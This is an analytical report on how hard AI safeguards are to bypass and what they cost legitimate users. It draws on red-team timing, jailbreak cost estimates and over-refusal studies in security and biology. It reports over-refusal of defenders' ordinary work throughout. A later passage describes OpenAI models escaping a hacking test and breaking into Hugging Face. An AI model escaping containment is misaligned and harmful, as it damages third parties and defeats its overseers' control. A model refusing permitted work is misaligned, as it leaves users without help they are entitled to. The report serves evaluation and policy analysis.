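| Knowledge of the target | 0 for public information | 11 for the developer's most closely guarded secrets |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for access that is difficult to get |
| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment | 9 for several kinds of custom-built equipment |

An attack with fewer than 10 points is within reach of an attacker with "basic" potential, and one with 25 or more is beyond even "high" potential. If an expert needs seven hours, public information and an ordinary computer to bypass an AI safeguard, the attack scores 6 points, all for expertise. It would score the same if the expert needed only ten minutes, because all times up to a day score the same. The points are therefore too coarse for today's AI safeguards, but the list of factors is useful because, unlike a figure in hours, it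 separates skill and inside knowledge from time.

### Why delay needs an alarm

A safe's delay protects its contents only if the part that remains after detection is longer than the response time. Suppose the hospital keeps its opioids in a TL-30 safe, which holds out for 30 minutes, and a guard needs 12 minutes to reach the pharmacy. If an alarm sounds when the thief starts work, the guard arrives with 18 minutes to spare. Without an alarm, the thief has all night, so a 30-minute delay is of little use.

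The developer of a hosted model can respond to a jailbreak by closing the user's account, fixing the flaw or restricting the model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical developer that can do this within a month of noticing a problem. They simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly became available to everyone, using example values for the number and persistence of attackers. In this example a month was fast enough, because the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable limit. The rise was slow because attackers needed a long time to complete their projects even with the model's full help.

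It would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. Only an immediate response would help against an attack as quick as Claude Code's.

Detection also becomes more likely with every attempt. If each blocked request had a 1% chance of getting an account closed, only about 13% of accounts would survive 200 blocked requests, and almost none would survive 1,000. Some methods need more than 1,000 requests. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), testers at the UK AI Security Institute sent thousands of automated prompts to one system before it gave them instructions for making a lethal mixture. A developer that watches for such bursts could make this kind of attack much harder, if the attacker can't easily open another account.

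A fast bypass that triggers an alarm can be less dangerous than a slow one that nobody notices, but measuring only the hours a bypass takes makes the fast one look worse.

### From a single time to a curve

Most published results give the time until a red team finds its first universal jailbreak. An attacker with a long project needs many answers, so the more useful measure is the *evasion cost*, the time or money a person must spend bypassing safeguards to get a given number of harmful requests answered. Clymer and colleagues describe how to measure it, but their paper doesn't report an actual test.

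Specialists in the threat first choose a set of harmful requests that represents the whole path to the harm, because omitting a well-guarded step would make the project look easier than it is. If there are too many paths to cover, the developer can choose requests that are unusually close to harmless work, because if testers can't get those answered, they probably can't get the others answered either.

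A paid red team then tries to get answers from the model with its safeguards on. Team members can take the requests in any order and word them as they like. They can also search the internet, use other models and buy bypasses from other people, since a real attacker could do the same. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards.

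The testers need a reason to succeed. An employee who owns shares in the developer may lose money if the test delays a launch. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest hiring contractors who have no stake in the company, paying them a bonus for successful bypasses, and dropping those who fall far behind the others. The developer can also run a public competition that pays only for results.

Account bans need a separate test, because a red team whose members were actually banned would spend much of its time opening new accounts. During the main test, the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open another account. Experts estimate the time for methods that testers can't legally try, such as using a stolen passport.

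The result is a curve for each tester, plotting answered requests against hours. Two invented testers, Ana and Ben, each with a set of 50 requests, illustrate why the curve's shape matters.

Ana gets no answers for the first 12 hours, so her curve starts flat. Then she finds a bypass that works on 30 of the requests, and the curve climbs steeply as she gets all 30 answered by hour 16. The other 20 requests concern a better-guarded step. Her curve stays flat until hour 40, when she finds a second bypass and gets 10 more answers in four hours. The developer would have banned her four times, and in the separate test, getting a new account took five hours. That adds 20 hours, for a total of 64 hours to get 40 answers.

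Ben never finds a reusable bypass, so he has to work for each answer separately. He gets about one every 1.6 hours and is never banned. His curve is nearly a straight line, and it also reaches 40 answers at 64 hours.

Their averages are the same, but Ana's result should worry the developer more. If she published her first bypass, other people could skip her 12 hours of searching and get 30 answers in about four hours, plus any time lost to bans. Ben has nothing comparable to publish. The developer can at least fix the flaw Ana found, but no single fix would stop Ben's slow, steady progress.

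The hypothetical developer in the paper retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered bypasses, which further complicates the test. A tester who gets 30 answers in an afternoon would finish before the next update, but a novice working on a real project might not need that many in a day. Clymer and colleagues would therefore update the safeguards during the test after every three answers, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. The number three is an assumption about how fast a novice can use the answers. If an agent can use hundreds a day, the test overstates the friction.

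The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours it tested. This is the weakest step. At hour 11, nothing in Ana's curve suggested she was about to get 30 answers. Clymer and colleagues recommend that testing continue for as long as customers can use the model, with some testers searching for months. A later calculation can use the curve to estimate expected harm, but it can't correct for testing that ended too soon.

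### What the UK institute measured

The best public record of bypass times comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models in cooperation with their developers. In its best-known comparison, which used requests about biological misuse, an expert took about 10 minutes to bypass the safeguards of one leading model and more than seven hours to bypass those of another released six months later. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the difference as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

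The kind of work changed as well as the time. The expert found and applied a publicly known weakness in the older model, but had to develop a new attack for the newer one, which the institute expects would take a novice far longer. Removing the easy, public route probably does more to stop novices than adding hours does. But the 40-fold figure compares only two models, so it doesn't establish an industry-wide trend.

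Friction also varies within a single model. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in a talk that his team took about five hours to bypass one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). The developer had invested heavily in protecting one narrow field, so the five-hour figure greatly overstates how well the rest of the model is protected. Friction differs between companies' models too, and Davies put the time at about 30 minutes for some recent ones and five hours for others.

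These differences reflect the developers' effort more than the models' general capability. In a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. A developer therefore has to measure each new model, because it can't assume that a more capable successor will be harder to bypass.

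In 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT‑5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. The institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

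OpenAI searched much harder for weaknesses in the next model. Its release report, *GPT-5.6*, says the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to find universal jailbreaks automatically. The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of the same report. Forkast, a trade publication, adds that they worked for long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks reported before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. How hard a developer searches is evidently a poor substitute for measuring what a different, skilled attacker can do.

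All these times come from people with unusual advantages. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also let the testers read the reasoning of its internal monitors, and switched off some enforcement so they could examine one part of the system at a time. An outsider with the same skill would have started with much less information and might have lost several accounts.

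That makes the institute's hours a cautious estimate for one outsider, just as a safe's rating is cautious for one burglar. The hours aren't necessarily cautious for the whole public, because thousands of people may look for a bypass in a popular model, and some will try ideas that a small team never considered.

Hours of expert work may also become a less important part of the cost of a jailbreak. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that can generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool spends more on queries and computing and less on skilled labour. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and has said his team is working on better ones.

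### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, estimates the cost in money instead. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports tests of four leading models in July 2026. The researchers collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that combines them into possible bypasses. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts. A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

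The estimated price of finding one is roughly a product of three quantities:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate

If an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in 50 works, and each candidate takes 20 attempts on average, the attacker can expect to pay 0.05 × 50 × 20 = $50. These numbers are invented for illustration. A developer can raise the expected cost tenfold by making successful candidates ten times rarer.

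The price per attempt comes from what the developer charges to use the model. The number of candidates depends on how often they succeed and how similar they are to each other. Ten successful variations on one idea reveal fewer independent weaknesses than ten different ideas, so the full formula gives near-duplicates less weight.

The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker spends money. Timm and colleagues assume an economical attacker who first tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. The remaining candidates get a full test of 103 requests, enough to tell fairly reliably whether a candidate clears the three-quarters mark. The table gives the estimated cost for such an attacker.

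| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Above $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Above $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

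In four of the five fields, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206. Biology was the exception, which fits the UK institute's finding that developers protect it best. xAI, which makes Grok, had apparently strengthened its safeguards only in biology. Expert-built candidates produced 10 universal jailbreaks in that field for the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, the tests found about as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

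FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives lower figures: $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are averages across all five fields, calculated by dividing the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They don't correct for near-duplicates, so the figures in the table better indicate the cost of finding the first universal jailbreak.

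The entries listed as above $14,200 are estimated lower bounds, not measured prices. In those cases, a search of 1,000 random combinations found no universal jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues calculated how common one could be without the search finding it. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a search of that size would find at least one about 95% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to suppose that no more than about 3 in 1,000 work, which means an attacker would have to test at least 333 candidates on average. Testing that many would cost $14,200.

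The floor holds only if at least one of the combinations the software can produce is a universal jailbreak. If none is, an attacker could spend any amount on this method and never succeed. The floor is also the same in all twelve cases where the search failed, including Grok's and Gemini's biological safeguards. It mainly reflects how many candidates FAR.AI tried, so it can't show which of those safeguards is strongest.

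Most importantly, the floor applies to only one type of attack. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods, in which an attacker uses the model's responses to improve the next attempt, because these are often more complex and expensive. The UK institute's results for GPT‑5.6 show how much this omission can matter. An expert who charges $200 an hour and finds a bypass in six hours costs $1,200, less than a tenth of the supposed floor.

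The two results are compatible. The institute's experts could adapt their attacks, and OpenAI mitigated the bypasses they reported before the release. But a customer who read only that GPT‑5.6 Sol costs over $14,200 to bypass would overestimate the strength of its safeguards.

For the weaker models, the dollar figures could be too low or too high. The formula counts charges for using the model but not the attacker's labour or the cost of writing the software and replacing banned accounts. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without FAR.AI's tools, the results are a comparison between models, not an absolute price. Even with the tools, an attacker who skips the cheap first test and runs every candidate through the full one would pay five to eleven times as much.

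An expert might spend much less. For Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 expert-built candidates (77%) were universal in at least one field, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones (6%). The grading software also missed about 24% of the harmful answers that human reviewers identified in a separate check, so the test may have undercounted successful bypasses.

The ranking is more reliable than the prices, because when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to bypass and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest. The results are good evidence that two large developers had left cheap, known bypasses open in four fields, but weaker evidence of what a particular criminal would have to spend.

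### How a measurement can mislead

Announcements often include an average refusal rate, which is easy to compute. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT‑6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. This is an improvement, but an attacker who needs only one success can keep trying. If each attempt had the same chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker would need six attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success against GPT‑5.6 Sol, and 34 against Astra. The extra 28 attempts might take an hour by hand or a few seconds with a program.

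Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses a request will often refuse a close copy of it, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for suspicious accounts. An attacker could therefore need many more than 34 attempts. They could also need fewer if a few kinds of attack work nearly every time and the rest never do, since they would soon learn which to use. A curve for each tester can distinguish these cases, which the average can't.

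The time to a first discovery is also misleading because many people can reuse the same bypass. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and 100 people then use it, the search averages out to about four minutes per user. The smart-card industry adapts the Common Criteria score to account for this, giving separate points for discovering an attack and for carrying it out once someone has described it. An AI red team could do the same by writing down its bypass, giving the instructions to a novice and timing how long the novice takes to get useful answers.

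Prices on criminal markets would be another direct measure of reuse. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers buy bypasses whenever the price falls below what a novice might conceivably pay. Each purchase would let developers fix a weakness and show them how much sellers charge for a way around the safeguard. A reliable buyer could encourage more people to look for bypasses, so developers would need to fix them quickly.

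The hours an expert tester needs to get past a safeguard understate the friction for a novice who works alone and overstate it for a novice who has copied a published method. Subject knowledge also matters, because a tester with a doctorate in virology notices when the model's answer is wrong and asks again, while a novice might waste a month in the laboratory on the same answer. Evaluators can reproduce that loss by withholding the correct answers from testers and heavily penalising wrong submissions. Clymer and colleagues consider this the most realistic method, but it stops working once testers have seen the answers or can find them elsewhere.

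The main version of the test uses a more cautious rule. Testers don't know the answers in advance, but they can submit as often as every five minutes without a penalty. This makes the task easier than a novice's real task, so the safeguard should be at least as strong in practice as in the test. But a developer that makes every assumption in the attacker's favour may restrict a model that was safe enough.

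Ending a test too early can make a weak safeguard look strong. If Ana's employer had stopped paying her after 11 hours, it would have reported that she found nothing. Much longer tests have the same problem. Anthropic's red team spent about 1,736 hours on the company's two-stage classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If bypasses turned up at a constant rate, the reasoning behind FAR.AI's floor shows that this result would still be compatible with one every 580 hours or so. At that rate, a small team could expect to work for months before finding one, but 580 members of the public could expect to find one within a day if each tried for an hour.

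Assuming a constant rate overstates how much the public would find, since most people have less skill than a professional red team and many would repeat one another's failures. Even so, a developer should report how long the search lasted and why it stopped, not only that it found nothing, because a search that stopped for lack of money is weaker evidence than one that stopped because the red team had nothing left to try.

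Finally, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues showed in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) that bypassed models can perform worse than the same models do normally, which would reduce what an attacker gains. But according to Timm and colleagues, Zhu, Wang and colleagues found in *Jailbroken frontier models retain their capabilities* (2026) that this loss disappears as models become more capable. The UK institute's own bypasses also gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A developer should therefore assume no loss of quality unless it has measured one for the bypass in question.

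Testing for quality is still worthwhile because it can reveal that a reported bypass is harmless. FAR.AI's test checks whether an answer is specific and relevant, but not whether it is correct. Some of its universal jailbreaks may have produced confident but wrong answers, which would slow a novice down more than a refusal.

### What a claim about friction should state

A claim about friction should cover the six points below. The examples describe an imaginary test of a biological safeguard.

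| What to state | Example with invented numbers |
|---|---|
| Who attacked, with what skill and access | Five professional testers without inside information, and ten science graduates who had never tried to bypass a model |
| Which requests they tried | 60 requests covering every stage of one project, with each answer graded against the unguarded model's |
| How long they took, and when they stopped | The fastest professional took 40 hours to get ten answers; no graduate succeeded within the limit of 100 hours |
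| What it cost | $900 in charges for using the model, plus the fastest tester's 40 hours of labour |
| How reusable the bypass was | It worked on 45 of the 60 requests; a graduate with written instructions needed 30 minutes to use it; a fix stopped it after two days |
| How detectable the attack was | Monitoring flagged four of the five professionals before their tenth answer, and a replacement account took six hours to open |

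## Measuring what friction costs legitimate users

Developers have much weaker evidence about how their safeguards hinder legitimate users than about how attackers could get past them. Red teams are paid to report every way they find past a safeguard, but nobody pays a hospital engineer to report that a model refused to help her.

### What to count

The simplest measure is the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks. But a user can lose far more than one answer when a request is blocked, and some safeguards burden users without blocking anything.

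| Cost | How to measure it | What the figure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refused answers | The share of legitimate requests that the safeguard blocks | Questions that users have stopped asking |
| Weakened answers | Experts compare answers with and without the safeguard | Omissions that even the experts don't notice |
| Lost time | Minutes from a block to a usable answer, or days from an application to approval | Damage that happens while the user waits |
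| Abandoned work | Tasks that users drop after a block | Tasks that they never start |
| Lost privacy | The number of people who hand over identity documents or give up zero data retention | The harm if someone later leaks the records |
| Users who leave | Customers who move to less guarded models, and their reasons | People who never signed up |

Weakened answers are especially hard to count if the developer hides them, because users don't know to report them and may blame their own question. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to quietly degrade the model's answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing leading language models. Critics objected so strongly that Anthropic switched the next day to openly passing such requests to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

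A simple count also treats all refusals alike. A student who has to reword a question about yeast loses a minute, while the hospital's engineer could lose a night during a break-in. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating each kind of request on five scales, including its benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to make it. The scales are meant for deciding what to refuse, but a developer could also use these two to give more weight to the false refusals that matter most.

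### Why most blocked requests may be legitimate

If attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier will block many more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 100 million requests and 1 in 100,000 is malicious. There are then 1,000 malicious requests and 99,999,000 legitimate ones. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests stops 950 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it blocks 499,995 legitimate requests, or about 526 for each malicious one it catches. The general formula is:

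legitimate requests blocked per malicious one caught = (false-flag rate × legitimate requests) ÷ (catch rate × malicious requests)

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Legitimate requests blocked per malicious one caught |
|---|---|
| No change | 526 |
| 1 request in 10,000 is malicious | 53 |
| 1 request in a million is malicious | 5,263 |
| The classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of legitimate requests | 53 |
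| The classifier wrongly flags 5% | 5,263 |
| The classifier catches 50% of malicious requests | 1,000 |
| The classifier catches every malicious request | 500 |

The ratio depends heavily on how common attacks are and how often the classifier wrongly flags legitimate requests. It depends much less on the catch rate, since even a perfect one only lowers the ratio from 526 to 500. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of protection. Catching only half the malicious requests about doubles the ratio, but it lets through 500 malicious requests instead of 50.

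Whether 526 false refusals are too many depends on how much harm the malicious request could do. If each false refusal wastes five minutes, legitimate users lose about 44 hours for every malicious request caught. That loss would be well worth accepting to block a necessary step towards a biological weapon, but far too large to justify blocking a clumsy phishing email.

Developers can't easily measure the formula's inputs. Attacks that the classifier misses don't appear in its logs, so the number of malicious requests is always an estimate. Even the false-flag rate is uncertain for dual-use work, because reviewers often can't tell a user's purpose either. Developers can get more reliable figures by testing the classifier on requests from people they have already verified, although those people may not be typical.

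A low overall rate can also hide a very high rate among specialists. In the same invented service, suppose security specialists make 1 million of the 100 million requests, and the classifier wrongly flags 40% of theirs and 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still about 0.5%. Most customers would hardly notice the classifier, while the specialists would find the service nearly useless. If half of them then left, the overall rate would fall to about 0.3%, even though the classifier had not improved.

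### Student defenders and the models of 2024

Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, has produced some of the most detailed figures on refusals in security work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so every refusal was a mistake. The refusal rate was 12.2% overall, but 43.8% for system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% for malware analysis and 18.9% for incident response.

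*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), Scale's blog post about the study, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals. In the paper, the figure also includes softer refusals, such as advice to consult a professional, and generic answers that leave out usable details.

A program labelled the answers by searching them for phrases typical of refusals. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about a suspicious file could easily contain, so the program may have overcounted refusals in malware analysis. Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and counted 35% as refusals, while the program counted 50%. The true overall rate is therefore probably below 12.2%. It is hard to say how far below, because the program found refusals far more often in those 200 answers than in the full set, so they weren't a typical sample.

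Campbell and colleagues also report that the models refused no log analysis requests, but this result covers only requests about the least alarming logs. The researchers sorted requests by keyword and checked for log analysis last, so a request about a log that mentioned malware or a breach went into another category.

Requests containing words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 2.72 times as often as other requests (30.5% against 11.2%). These rates imply that only about one request in 20 contained such a word. The words alone don't explain the refusals. When Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals from these words and from claims of authorisation, the predictions scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the meaning of the whole request scored 0.83. The models apparently reacted to how closely a request resembled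 a harmful one, and defenders' requests often resemble harmful ones.

Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. The gap may partly reflect harder tasks. Attackers make the same claims, so there is some reason not to rely on them. The result supports checking such claims outside the conversation, through verified access.

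The study's main limitation is its age, since the models it tested all date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT‑4o 10.2% and Llama‑3.3‑70B 6.6%. The study also doesn't show how the refusals affected the students. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper doesn't include the result.

Measurements of security work on 2026 models are scarcer. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.4 refused legitimate security operations in two or three of five runs. Two refusals in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%. The paper also argues for specialised security models, and a high refusal rate would support that argument. It blames safeguards when models call code "potentially vulnerable" instead of giving a definite verdict, but the models may simply have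 been unsure. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates across the leading models but gives no figures.

### What tests in biology count as a mistake

Biology has more measurements of 2026 models, but the results depend on what each test asks and which refusals it counts as mistakes.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design, repeating each request five times. The requests came in groups of three that set the same task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95% across models. The friction a protein designer faces therefore depends largely on which company's model the laboratory uses.

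Across all models, 30.2% of responses were refusals and 15.8% were partial answers. Counting only refusals would have missed about a third of the responses that were less than full answers.

Weidener and colleagues also note that a refusal can stop an entire automated project. Biologists now use models to run chains of programs in which each step depends on the one before. If every step had an independent 0.5% chance of a false refusal, a chain of 50 steps would have a 22% chance of at least one. A person can reword the question or ask a colleague, but an agent running overnight may stop without anyone noticing until morning.

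Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model refuses the right requests by subtracting the share of harmless requests it refuses from the share of high-risk requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more requests overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting better at detecting high-risk requests, which suggests it refused more harmless ones.

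This score still doesn't fully measure how much refusals hinder scientists. The high-risk requests described legitimate research, yet refusing them raises the score. A model with a perfect score of 1 would refuse every scientist who asked for help with those proteins. Weidener and colleagues also wrote the requests from templates, and they work for a company in this field that had run into such refusals. Their results are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a working biologist gets blocked.

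*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, including 144 harmless questions that a model should always answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on these prompts. One of them, Beam, had the second-best score (64.6%) on the prompts that a model should refuse, and did only slightly worse than the others on the harmless questions. On questions like these, a stricter model need not be much less helpful.

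The main difference between the two tests is that BioTIER's harmless questions cover safe topics and general or widely known facts about risky ones, while RefusalBench's prompts request working methods. A model may therefore answer a student's questions freely but refuse too many of a professional's to be usable. Fable 5's biology users had a similar experience after Anthropic retrained its classifier.

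BioTIER also includes 149 prompts about research that is legitimate but open to misuse, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Marshall and colleagues think a model should refuse these for ordinary users and answer them for verified researchers. This policy is sensible, but it means that refusing an unverified virologist counts as a correct response. If no developer offers her a way to prove who she is, she can't get the answer, and the test results don't reflect her loss.

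### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The responders then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

The responders first tried leading models hosted by other companies. The work required sending those models large amounts of real attack commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Like the hospital's engineer, the responders looked no different from an attacker. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

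The team switched to GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face estimates such work would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials it referred to, inside the company.

The account is first-hand, but it doesn't measure how much the refusals hindered the response. Hugging Face hasn't said how many requests the safeguards blocked or how long it took to set up the other model. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post for the security company Cisco Talos, claims that the switch delayed the response. It probably did, but the delay could have been twenty minutes or most of a day.

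On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had caused the break-in. They had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had run the test with fewer refusals than usual and without the classifiers it uses in its products. By the time OpenAI's staff made contact, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and begun reconstructing it with open models. OpenAI then added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber. The approval came too late for the initial response, though it can help with later work.

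Critics of safeguards cited the case widely. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, the consultant Lukasz Olejnik argues that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. The case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but it is little help in judging how much they hinder criminals, because the intrusion came from a developer's own test with the safeguards turned down. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures", although its co-founder Clement Delangue called for giving all defenders more powerful models without restrictions.

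In August, OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, which its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends as the starting point for most defenders. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told ITPro, in *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, that Blue fixes the problem Hugging Face's responders had. That claim goes too far, because the models named in the later account were Anthropic's, and OpenAI's programme can't unblock them. Anthropic's Defense Access has covered incident response since October. Neither company appears to have tested its new tier on the Hugging Face logs, which would be a simple way to check whether the problem is gone.

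Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before an attack. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns responders not to assume their tools will work on real attack material. The advice suits a company with its own computing hardware and AI specialists. A small hospital may have neither, and Bianco points out that most organisations couldn't have switched as Hugging Face did. He also recommends that security teams track how often models refuse their requests. If many teams published those figures, developers would have much better evidence.

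### Practitioners' complaints and the developers' reply

Individual users have described the safeguards of mid-2026 in detail. These anecdotes can't show how common a problem is, but they reveal burdens that a refusal rate doesn't measure.

Mike Loukides, who compiles a monthly list of technology trends for O'Reilly Radar, built a tool that used Claude to read roughly a dozen news sites each day and summarise the important articles. After a couple of months the tool stopped working because the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5 had flagged it as possible cybersecurity work. When he asked why, Claude's answer cited its own description of one site as a source of news about vulnerabilities and exploits. A model's explanation of a block is weak evidence, but the tool did work in a new session after he changed the description. The original session repeated the same error whatever he asked, so a single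 false alarm made him lose the whole conversation.

Loukides accepts that no classifier can be perfect and understands why a developer would judge a whole conversation instead of single requests. He objects mainly to the unpredictability, since users can't know in advance what the safeguards allow and the limits can change overnight. A developer that counts blocked requests would record a few errors and miss that someone could no longer rely on the tool.

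Other complaints come from people trying to protect their own software. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol refused its team's security requests, and how Fable 5's safeguards flagged a scan of OpenWorker, the team's own project. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer says that Claude Code found a security flaw in his product, but that its safeguards then stopped him while he was fixing it. He could have applied for fewer restrictions, but he objected to waiting several days, showing an identity document and losing any exemption from data retention. He used GLM 5.3 instead, which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it.

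The engineer eventually got his product fixed, but he lost some time and was quite angry. Anthropic lost more than it might seem, because it can't monitor work that people do with another company's model, and it no longer learns about false refusals from a user who has left.

The developers' main reply is that strict safeguards let them release stronger models sooner. This claim appeared in the error message Loukides received ("intentionally broad safeguards allow us to deliver more capabilities faster"), and Anthropic defended the launch of Fable 5 in the same way. If the alternative really is to withhold a model for two months, most customers are better off with early access and some false refusals. Even a virologist who can't use the new model for her work loses nothing from its early release, as long as her old model still works as before.

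That last condition doesn't always hold. Loukides already had a working tool, and the safeguard took it away. The reply is also difficult to check, because only the developer knows how long a more precise classifier would have taken to build. Outsiders can at least see whether blocks become less frequent after the release. Anthropic's own figures show large falls between June and November, but the engineer published his complaint on 19 November, more than five months after Fable 5 came out. Even a much better classifier doesn't help a team in the middle of a break-in if it arrives two months later.

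## How long the friction lasts

A safeguard burdens legitimate users every day, so it matters how long it keeps hindering attackers. The friction can weaken when someone publishes a bypass, another company offers the same help behind weaker safeguards, or an open-weight model becomes good enough to provide that help.

A published bypass removes friction fastest, but on a hosted model the effect lasts only until the developer closes the bypass. Friction may therefore fall and recover many times over the model's life. There is little public evidence on how long published bypasses keep working. A competitor's weak safeguards last until the competitor improves them, while an open-weight release is permanent.

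### The cheapest route that works

An attacker doesn't have to defeat the strongest safeguard on the market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that company A's model could do a certain job for $50 in usage charges if it had no safeguards. Bypassing A's safeguards brings the total to $1,250. Company B's model can do the same job, and its weaker safeguards bring the total there to only $350. The attacker goes to B, so what A's safeguard adds is:

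cheapest adequate route with the safeguard − cheapest adequate route without it = $350 − $50 = $300

If A doubled the cost of bypassing its safeguard, the attacker would pay no more. If B raised the attacker's total cost of using its model to $1,000, A's existing safeguard would add $950 to what the attacker pays. Once an open-weight model can do the job for $60 of rented computing, A's safeguard adds $10. FAR.AI's prices suggest that real developers differ as much as A and B do.

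If B's model can't do the job at all, A's safeguard adds the full $1,200. A safeguard is therefore worth most on capabilities that only the leading models have, and its value drops when a second, less guarded model gains them. A developer that leads the field can't excuse weak safeguards by pointing to a competitor's less capable model.

Attackers also differ in which routes they can find. A patient attacker will compare models, but someone acting on impulse may try only the app already on their phone. A's safeguard still works against that person after an open-weight model has caught up.

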